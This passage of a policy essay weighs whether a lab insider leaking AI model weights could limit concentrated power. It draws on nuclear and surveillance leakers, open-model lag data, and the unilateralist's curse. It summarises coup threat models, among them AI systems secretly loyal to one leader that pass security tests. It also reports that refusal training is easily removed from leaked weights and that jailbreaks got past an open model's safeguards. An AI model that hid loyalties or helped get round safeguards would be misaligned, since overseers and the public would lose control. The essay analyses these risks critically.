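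Rotblat's resignation didn't stop the bomb, and because he was forced to stay silent, it couldn't start a debate among his colleagues. His influence came later, when he campaigned openly against nuclear weapons and helped to found Pugwash, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to measure how much this work reduced the danger, but it gave nobody a weapon, and he could change course if he turned out to be wrong.

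Other lawful dissenters fared worse. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954 after advising against the hydrogen bomb. Gusterson concludes that the American authorities punished dissent more heavily than espionage. That is true if Oppenheimer is compared with Hall, but Fuchs went to prison, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for atomic spying in 1953.

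### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away his own technology to protect citizens from their government. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. That year the US Senate was considering an anti-crime bill with a non-binding clause that asked makers of secure communications equipment to let the government read users' messages. In a court declaration published by the digital-rights group EFF, Zimmermann cited the bill as a reason for writing PGP.

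Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP*, republished by the Nakamoto Institute, compares ordinary email to a postcard. If only a few people used envelopes, the authorities might suspect them of hiding something, but nobody looks suspicious when everyone uses one. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to encrypt their messages, including those with nothing to hide.

American law then restricted the export of strong encryption much as it restricted weapons, and foreigners could download PGP from the internet. Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993. A federal grand jury took up the case, and prosecutors demanded his email records, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Zimmermann always said he hadn't put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, so no court decided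 whether anyone had broken the law.

The three-year investigation disrupted Zimmermann's life but made PGP more popular. The government later rewrote its export rules, and the Internet Hall of Fame attributes this to the obvious difficulty of containing software. Criminals could use PGP too, and police and intelligence agencies lost access to some messages they might otherwise have read. Zimmermann wasn't giving away an employer's secrets, so this wasn't an unauthorised release. His case shows that a government may treat publishing software as a possible crime even when the author owns it.

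### Edward Snowden and Joshua Schulte

Snowden and Schulte both worked in American intelligence and leaked on a large scale. Snowden mainly disclosed what his government was doing, while Schulte leaked the tools it used.

Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large archive of documents and said he wanted the public to know what the government was doing in its name. One of the first stories revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Congress passed a law that ended the programme in 2015. In September 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had gone beyond what Congress had authorised (quoted in EPIC's *Appeals Court*, 2020). The court thought it might also be unconstitutional but didn't decide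 the point.

The case concerned four Somali immigrants convicted of supporting terrorists. Officials had cited it as a success for the programme, but the judges found such claims "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record" (South China Morning Post, *NSA mass spying exposed by Snowden was illegal, US court rules*). They still upheld the convictions (Setzer, 2020, *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*).

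The ruling supports Snowden's judgement of one programme but doesn't justify everything he took. A congressional committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents had nothing to do with individual privacy and that the damage to national security was tremendous. The United States charged him with espionage in 2013, and he has lived in Russia since. After the ruling, he said he had never imagined he would live to see the courts condemn the NSA's activities, according to DW's *US court rules NSA surveillance program was illegal* (2020).

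Schulte helped write hacking tools for the CIA. In 2016, while still working there, he sent a huge collection of them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. WikiLeaks began releasing files in 2017 under the name Vault 7. They showed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones and tried to turn televisions into listening devices (Fortune, 2024). WikiLeaks published mostly documents about the tools and at first held back working code, so the public received less than Schulte had handed over.

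Joshua Schulte's motive is disputed. WikiLeaks said its source wanted a public debate about whether the CIA's hacking exceeded its powers. Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on the agency, according to the South China Morning Post's *40 years in prison for ex-CIA coder Joshua Schulte*. Schulte denied being the source. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, mostly for the leak but also for other crimes, including possession of child abuse images. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls it the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying. The judge had "no doubt" that the damage was massive but said its full extent would probably never be known.

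### Whether the danger was real, who gained, and what else was possible

The American monopoly that Hall feared was real, but the fascist government he imagined using it never came to power. He was predicting a country's politics, and no document could have proved him right. Snowden had records of surveillance that was already happening, which a court could later compare with the law. The clause that alarmed Zimmermann never became law, but the NSA's phone-records programme later showed that his distrust of the state was reasonable. The Vault 7 files showed that the CIA had a secret store of hacking tools, as one would expect of a spy agency, but they led to no ruling that it had used them illegally.

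Hall and Fuchs strengthened only one government, Stalin's, which was among the most repressive in the world. A Soviet bomb might have deterred a fascist America from attacking other countries, but it would not have protected Americans from their own government. PGP gave anyone with a computer some protection, and Snowden's documents gave voters information they could use to demand a change in the law. The Vault 7 files were useful to people who wanted to secure their phones, but also to the CIA's targets and to criminals looking for methods to copy.

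Hall had few good alternatives in 1944. If he had resigned, the army would probably have drafted him and the project would have continued. The physicist Niels Bohr, who also wanted an understanding with the Soviets, argued for one to Roosevelt and Churchill that year and failed to persuade them. Hall had a better alternative after August 1945, when the world learned of the bomb and many of his colleagues began to argue openly for international control. He could have joined them, but he kept in touch with Soviet intelligence for several more years. Zimmermann could have relied on the political campaign against the Senate clause, which succeeded. Snowden could have disclosed the phone-records programme and left most of the archive behind. Anyone who wanted a debate about the CIA's hacking could have described the tools without handing over working copies.

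### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hall gave the Soviets information about the bomb, but they still had to build reactors and make plutonium, which took years. Model weights are a finished product that a recipient with enough computers can use at once. Hall's reports are more like a lab's training methods, which also save a competitor time but leave most of the work to be done. Weights lose their value sooner, however, because a leading AI model may have openly available equals within a year, while a bomb design from 1945 still works.

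The balance that Hall's defenders praise also depended on having only two nuclear powers at first, each able to threaten the other with retaliation. A second copy of a model doesn't give its holder a similar threat against the first holder. Nor could anyone negotiate limits with everyone who had downloaded a model, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually could over their arsenals.

Vault 7 is the closest case technically, because people can copy software as easily as model weights. But many hacking tools depend on flaws in phones and computers, and once the manufacturer repairs a flaw, tools that rely on it stop working on updated devices. No such repair could remove a leaked model's general abilities, such as writing propaganda or finding new flaws.

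PGP is the most encouraging precedent for someone who wants to give a technology to everyone, but its main use is defensive. One person's encryption doesn't make anyone else's email less private, and widespread use makes each user less conspicuous. By contrast, an AI model that helps one person secure a computer can also help another break into it.

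## Whether spreading a model limits concentrated power

An insider who fears that a lab or a government is about to become too powerful might reason about a model much as Theodore Hall reasoned about the bomb. The argument has four steps:

1. A small group controls a decisive AI capability that nobody else has.
2. Releasing the weights gives other people the same capability.
3. Those people can then resist the group, compete with it or inspect what it has built.
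4. The group can no longer act without effective checks by others.

Spreading a model may not limit concentrated power, for two reasons. Open-weight models now match most leading closed ones within months, so a lab's monopoly on a capability may be short even without a leak. Weights are also of little use without computers to run them, and the organisations people fear most tend to own the most computers.

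### The case for openness

OpenAI's founders were early believers in this argument. In *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), they wrote that they wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible. The same month, Elon Musk, one of the founders, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. He reasoned that no small group would then have a superpower to itself.

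OpenAI soon had doubts about openness. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter still promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, but it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the company to publish less. This move away from openness is weak evidence against the approach, since a company that hopes to sell access to its models has commercial reasons to keep them closed.

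Openness gained much broader support in the summer of 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had come close to matching the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described it as an attempt to counter any move in Washington to ban or limit open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft.

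The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also argue that depending on a few closed models is a security risk, because a break-in or hidden fault at one company can harm everyone, and outsiders may not be able to detect it. If many people have the weights, more of them can look for the fault and repair it. The signatories add that defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI attackers already use. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

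Many of these companies would profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD, for instance, sell chips to anyone who wants to run such models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, although both offer mostly closed models. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything.

The letter gives an insider less support than its language suggests. Its signatories worry mostly about commercial concentration, such as customers depending on a few suppliers, rather than about a group using AI to take over a country. They defend a developer's freedom to publish its own weights, but they also write that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns".

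Some researchers defend openness more cautiously, by asking about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for assessing it. For each kind of misuse, an analyst describes the threat and works out how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the problem worse, and asks how easily society could defend itself against the increase. A model that only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse hadn't made this comparison, so nobody could tell from them how much danger open models added. They also listed benefits of openness, including that it gives more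 people the power to decide how models should behave.

The benefits of a leak, like its risks, depend on what it gives people that they don't already have, so an insider can't easily argue both that a release would break a dangerous monopoly and that it would give criminals nothing new.

Marginal risk can mislead people who use it for many decisions in a row. Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large danger that nobody chose to accept.

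### Amodei's reply

Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" for such a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepts that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagrees with the signatories about security. Developers can hardly apply guardrails to open weights or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them, so he thinks such models may pose a higher risk than closed ones. He also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a sufficiently capable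 model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence takes years even in the best case. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for such dangers before release.

His greatest fear, however, is concentrated power. He worries that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether those models have open weights, and suggests the most dangerous one may be a secret model that only China's army and security ministry can use. He would rather stop the sale of powerful chips to China, because he believes China can't overtake the United States without them.

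Anthropic benefits commercially when customers distrust open models, but that doesn't make the point about biology wrong. Amodei's reply is less useful to an insider who fears an American lab or the American government, because it discusses foreign dictatorships and criminals. His view that chips matter more than published weights is still relevant to that insider, as a calculation of the chips needed to run a model shows.

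### How AI could help a few people seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about this danger within a country, including an established democracy. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the state running, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI more capable than people could take over these jobs, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without them.

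They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people in a lab or government could keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

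A leak would do little against an army of loyal machines, because its commander would still have the weapons even if the public had a copy of the software. A release would help more if the danger were a secret loyalty in the model, because examiners could search the weights for signs of it, though they might well miss one that a skilled developer had hidden. It would most directly affect a group whose power came from exclusive access to a capability, since others would then have it too.

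Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to supervise the leading projects more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI can't affect every critical system.

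Sharing a system with several institutions gives far fewer people access than publishing it does. An insider who leaks a model to prevent one coup might make another easier, because a public copy would also reach people planning coups in other countries, and they could undo any training that made it refuse to help.

### How long a lab's monopoly lasts

Releasing a model can only break a monopoly if one exists, so its effect depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding the date when a closed model first performed as well as the best open model.

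The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, combines many tests into one index of general capability. It estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI said the four-month gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, used a different index and found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

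Skill at breaking into computers matters more here than general ability, since it could help someone seize power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this skill with short technical tasks and with simulated networks that a model had to attack without human help. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged it similar on cyber tasks to a closed model released about four months earlier, and similar overall to one released about six months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined its successor, GLM-5.3.

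| Published | Measured by | What the test covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber skills | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
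| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days, or 177 for American models |

The lag in all these figures is between about three and seven months, with no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills shrank, while Epoch AI found that the general gap grew slightly. If someone had leaked the best publicly available closed model in December 2026, the world would probably have received its abilities only a few months early, which is less time than spies at Los Alamos are thought to have saved the Soviet bomb program.

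The monopoly could be more serious than this for two reasons. First, Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which an insider would know about and outsiders wouldn't. Second, a lead of a few months may be enough for a group that is ready to act, especially if AI speeds up the development of better AI and the leader pulls away. But the lag has stayed below a year through several generations of models, so anyone who claims that a lab has a permanent lead needs strong evidence.

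### What a rival can do with a copy

Suppose someone leaks a model with one trillion parameters, a realistic size given that Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte. A large server might hold eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total, so the model fits on one server with memory left over for the text it is working on.

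If each copy of a model needs eight chips, an organisation with a million chips can run 125,000 copies at once, while a rival with a thousand chips can run 125. If each copy did the work of one skilled employee, the organisation would have the workforce of a city and the rival that of a medium-sized firm. Storing the weights more compactly would let both run more copies, but the ratio would stay at a thousand to one. To match the organisation, a thousand such rivals would have to pool their chips and agree on how to use them.

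If the rival tries to rent more chips, it may find them scarce and expensive. Demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chip owners can also refuse to rent to the rival, and the organisation the insider fears may be one of those owners.

Because of this imbalance, a release supports inspection much better than it supports competition. Someone who wants to inspect the model needs only one copy. A university with a single suitable server could test whether the model favours its maker's interests, and the test would be just as valid if another organisation had a million chips.

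Competing with the organisation takes far more computing power. A company with 125 copies of a model can't serve as many customers or run as many experiments as one with 125,000, even if every copy is equally clever. The same goes for propaganda and surveillance, where the side with more copies can produce more messages or read more mail.

Resistance falls somewhere in between. A hospital might be able to find the weak points in its own network with a few copies of the model, because it has only one network to protect. But an attacker with 125,000 copies can search many places at once, and needs only one weakness that the hospital has missed. Whether the hospital benefits overall depends on how quickly it can fix weaknesses.

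### What the weights leave out

A leaked model stops improving unless its new holders can develop it further, so it falls behind. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its maker published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An organisation that loses one version to a leak can train the next one and guard it more carefully.

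To keep up, the recipients would need their own training data and people who know how to use it. Even lawful releases rarely include the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the recipe for its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla signed the July letter and has reason to present open models favourably, so its admission of this weakness is credible. A leaker who took only the weights would also leave behind the recipe and the engineers who understand what went wrong in earlier attempts.

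People who download the weights also get none of the organisation's authority or reach. A government can command an army and order a telephone company to hand over records. A large company has contracts and hundreds of millions of users, and its software may already run inside hospitals and ministries. In a seizure of power, these advantages could matter more than the model.

Still, the weights are valuable to an organisation that already has chips and staff. It could fine-tune the model and train other models on its answers, which is called distillation. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, even though they have fewer chips. Developers can already distil a closed model by sending it questions, but the company that runs it can limit the number of questions or close their accounts. With the weights, developers would avoid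 these limits. So a leak most helps recipients that were already nearly as strong as the lab, and helps ordinary citizens much less.

### Who else gains

Criminals may be among the first to gain, because many crimes take little computing power. A thousandfold disadvantage in computing power would severely weaken a rival company or a resistance movement, but it hardly matters to a thief who needs one successful attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack the Firefox web browser from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The computing cost about $1,000.

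A lab's safeguards would do little to stop this after a leak. Its filters and account monitoring run only on its own servers, and AISI writes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Amodei mentions promising research on training models in separate modules, which might make open weights safer, but a lab that never meant to publish its weights may not have taken such precautions.

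The case of Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of the harm an early leak might have done. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it was the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

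Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so might be tempted to exaggerate the dangers of its product. But AISI, which sells no models, had also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models. If an insider had leaked Mythos in April, attackers would have had it before defenders started their repairs. Yet for those five months Anthropic decided which organisations could use an unusually powerful hacking tool, and someone who distrusted the company could reasonably have called that a concentration of power.

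Hostile states would gain more than criminals. They have intelligence agencies to find a leaked model and engineers to adapt it, and some have large numbers of chips. An insider who leaks an American model because they fear the American government could strengthen a government with fewer checks on its power, as Hall did. Competitors of the organisation the insider fears would gain as well, and they might use the model more responsibly or be just as ruthless. If five companies have a dangerous capability instead of one, each has four rivals that can expose or oppose it, but there are also five sets of executives who might misuse it.

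### Narrower ways to spread control

A lab can give several institutions access to a model without giving up control of the weights. Defenders had this kind of access to Mythos. To guard against a seizure of power, the institutions should include some that can oppose the lab and the government, such as the legislature, the courts, opposition parties and independent auditors. They would need enough computing power to make real use of the model, and preferably access to the same version that the lab's leaders use. But the lab can withdraw access. An institution that may lose access by asking awkward questions can't check the lab effectively, so a law or a contract would have to guarantee that access.

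A trustee could hold a copy of the weights and hand them over only under conditions agreed in advance. Software companies already deposit source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the condition might be a court's finding that the lab's leaders had broken the law. The lab couldn't then destroy the evidence or keep the model for itself. But the trustee would need excellent security, because thieves would have a second place to attack, and the lab would have to deposit every new version. A government that had captured the lab might also put pressure on the trustee. If an insider sent the weights to a trustee without permission, the trustee would have no agreed conditions to follow.

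Staged release gives some users a model before others so that they can look for dangers and prepare. Z.ai, for example, published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is probably long enough to discover that a model is dangerous but too short for hospitals and small businesses to fix their computers. AISI sees the months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, and an unauthorised release takes that time away. But a staged release lets the developer choose who gets the model first, which may temporarily increase the power of a few favoured organisations.

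A lab can also publish evidence about a model while keeping the model itself private. Outsiders could learn what it can do, who has access to the most capable version and what rules it follows, and independent testers could confirm this. This avoids giving anyone a weapon, but it also gives no one a defence, so it works only where a regulator, a court or the voters can still act on what they learn. Since insiders usually fear what someone plans to do with a model rather than what the model can do, evidence of who is using it and for what may be more valuable than the weights.

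A lab could combine these methods by publishing its test results, letting auditors examine the weights on its premises and giving defenders an early version. Most of this requires agreement from the lab's leaders or pressure from a government. An insider can't arrange it alone during a crisis, so it has to be in place before anyone has reason to fear the people in charge.

### When a release would help and when it would do harm

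A public release could limit concentrated power if the organisation's power came mainly from having a capability no one else had, and if no open-weight model was likely to match that capability soon. The people the release was meant to help would need enough chips for what they wanted to do, and enough time to do it before the organisation trained something better. The capability would also have to help people protect themselves more than it helped them attack others.

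If a government used a secret model to forge recordings of its opponents, newspapers and courts with a copy of the model could learn to recognise the forgeries using only a few servers. This is about as favourable a case for spreading a model as one can construct, yet the newspapers and courts could detect the forgeries even if nobody else had access. Publishing the weights would let everyone else produce forgeries too.

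A release would probably do harm if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because one successful attacker could kill a great many people before any defence was ready. It would also do harm if a hostile government was best equipped to use the model, or if the organisation the insider feared could replace the leaked version within months while criminals kept using it. These dangers are hard to avoid with a leading general model, because its abilities are all in one set of weights. An insider can't release its ability to find faults in a hospital's network without also releasing its ability to exploit them.

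The best remaining argument for publishing everything is that the conspirators may already control the institutions that narrower methods rely on. But a group with that much control would probably also command the army and most of the country's chips, so citizens could do very little with the weights. Foreign governments could do more with them, and the insider would have to hope that those governments meant well.

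## When one person may decide for everyone

Anyone who publishes a model's weights makes a decision for all the people the model could help or harm, and none of them can reverse it. An insider may be honest and correct about the danger and still have no right to decide alone. Work on the unilateralist's curse explains why well-meaning people who can each act alone will act too often. Philosophers of whistleblowing have asked when someone may break an employer's secrecy, but they had documents in mind rather than software that anyone can run.

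### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each act without the others' consent. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon get out.

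One of the real cases that Bostrom and colleagues discuss resembles an AI leak. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

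The arithmetic behind the curse is short. Suppose that N insiders could each release a model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each insider estimates the value of a release and acts if the estimate is above zero. If p is the probability that any one of them wrongly arrives at a positive estimate, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that one insider judges correctly, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N do, assuming they judge independently.

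Suppose the true value of the release is −1, on a scale where zero means no difference to the world. Each insider's estimate has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. An insider favours release only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. The chance of a harmful release is therefore 0.16 if one insider can act, 0.58 if five can each act alone, and 0.97 if twenty can.

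Nobody in this example is selfish or careless, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines what happens. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

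The insiders can correct for the curse by demanding a higher estimate before they act. If each of the five releases the model only when they put its value at about 0.8 or more, the chance of a harmful release falls back to 16 per cent. This caution would rarely prevent a good release. If the true value were +1, the chance that at least one of the five acted would still be about 98 per cent. But a lone insider who applied the same standard, wrongly believing that four others could also act, would do so in fewer than 60 per cent of such cases instead of 84 per cent. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how many people could act, and an insider may not know this. In a lab where few people can access the weights, and even fewer know about the planned misuse, the number could be very small.

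Insiders at one lab won't judge independently, either. They read the same memos and hear the same rumours, so if one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues assume independent errors, but their model extends easily to errors that are correlated. For five insiders and a release worth −1, the figures are:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
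|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one insider wrongly favours release | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Estimate each must demand to bring that chance to 0.16 | About 0.8 | About 0.7 | 0 |
| Chance that their average estimate wrongly favours release | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when people's errors are correlated, because if five people would all make the same mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts on it is no higher than for one person alone. But their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right, since averaging five estimates reduces the error only if the estimates err in different ways. An insider whose whole team believes there is a plot should find out whether they all heard about it from the same person.

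### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way to comply is for the insiders to share their evidence and reasoning, which may end their disagreement. A conversation changed Connor Leahy's mind about publishing his copy of GPT-2. But people may not know who else could act, and well-informed people often go on disagreeing. Someone who asks colleagues about a possible leak also risks exposing the plan. An insider can still discuss the suspected misuse without mentioning a leak, and colleagues are most likely to catch a mistake about that.

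An insider can also correct for the curse in private, by supposing that everyone else who could act has decided against it and asking what the release is probably worth in that case. Sensible bidders do something similar when they offer less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the estimate that each person should demand to get the best results on average, if good and bad initiatives are equally common. It is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. (This is stricter than the 0.8 above because the aim is different. The earlier figure only limits how often the group makes one particular mistake.)

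*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the unilateralist's curse, so people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in any collective action. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt that real people can do the calculation. A frightened employee with little time is unlikely to manage it.

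The remaining option is for people to keep their own opinions and let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person able to act, would remove the bias, because only one estimate would count. A majority vote does better, and in the worked example a majority of five independent insiders would wrongly favour release only 3 per cent of the time. If a real vote is impossible, an insider can imagine one and act only if most of the others would probably agree.

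People can also follow existing laws and institutions, or create new ones. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until attendees at a conference the next February agreed on guidelines.

It isn't obvious who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly count the people able to take the step, who are relatively easy to identify, but they note that this leaves out millions of others who may have to live with the result. For a leading AI model, that could mean most of humanity. They note that it also leaves out people who thought the capability too dangerous to acquire. A researcher who refused to work at a frontier lab for that reason would have no say in whether to release its model.

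### Why a lab's staff may be too quiet

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. He would probably have lost a vote among his colleagues, since most people with clearance to read the study presumably thought that nobody should leak it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle of conformity. They admit that history doesn't clearly favour the principle, since dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed began much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes this point its main argument.

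Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also accept that the curse may have done good overall, if people were otherwise too deferential to authority. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case a deliberate rule of conformity would make them too cautious.

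The staff of an AI company have unusually strong reasons to conform. Many own shares in it, believe in its mission and like their colleagues. They also have reason to be afraid. Boot (2022) notes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, some of whom go to prison. These pressures can distort the judgement of staff who sincerely think they are weighing the public interest.

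Suppose that disclosing a planned misuse would really be worth +1, but pay, loyalty and fear lead everyone at the company to rate it two points too low. Their estimates then centre on −1, as in the earlier example. A majority of five would support disclosure only 3 per cent of the time, but there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them acted alone. Deferring to colleagues would almost guarantee silence, so the curse would help the public by making disclosure more likely.

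Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. If a report of wrongdoing has to pass through five managers and any of them can stop it, the most pessimistic one decides. If the report is worth +1 and the errors are the same size as before, the chance that at least one manager wrongly stops it is again 0.58, even if all five are honest.

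An insider who keeps quiet can usually still speak later, with better evidence, but published weights can't be taken back. Waiting therefore has an advantage unless the insider has good reason to think it will soon be too late to act. If a small group is about to use a model to take over a country, for example, silence can be as irreversible as a release, because nobody may get a second chance to expose the plan.

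These objections are reasons for someone to speak out, but a dissenter can do that without releasing a model. If the dissenter discloses evidence instead, people with no stake in the company can correct the dissenter if they are too alarmed, and the group if it is too complacent.

### Four accounts of justified whistleblowing

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote the conditions that The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* calls the standard framework. His original wording, which Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, concerns engineers who want to warn the public about an unsafe product. De George permits this if the harm would be "serious and considerable" and the engineers have told their superiors and then exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial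 observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

De George thus permits a warning without proof. This is reasonable for a product, because a company can answer a false alarm with its own test results and recover. Nobody can correct a mistaken release that way, so a release should be permissible only if the insider meets the two stricter conditions. TU Delft's *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering* gives a version of the last condition in which the disclosure must be likely to prevent the harm "at reasonable cost". For a model, that cost includes any harm criminals and hostile states do with their copies.

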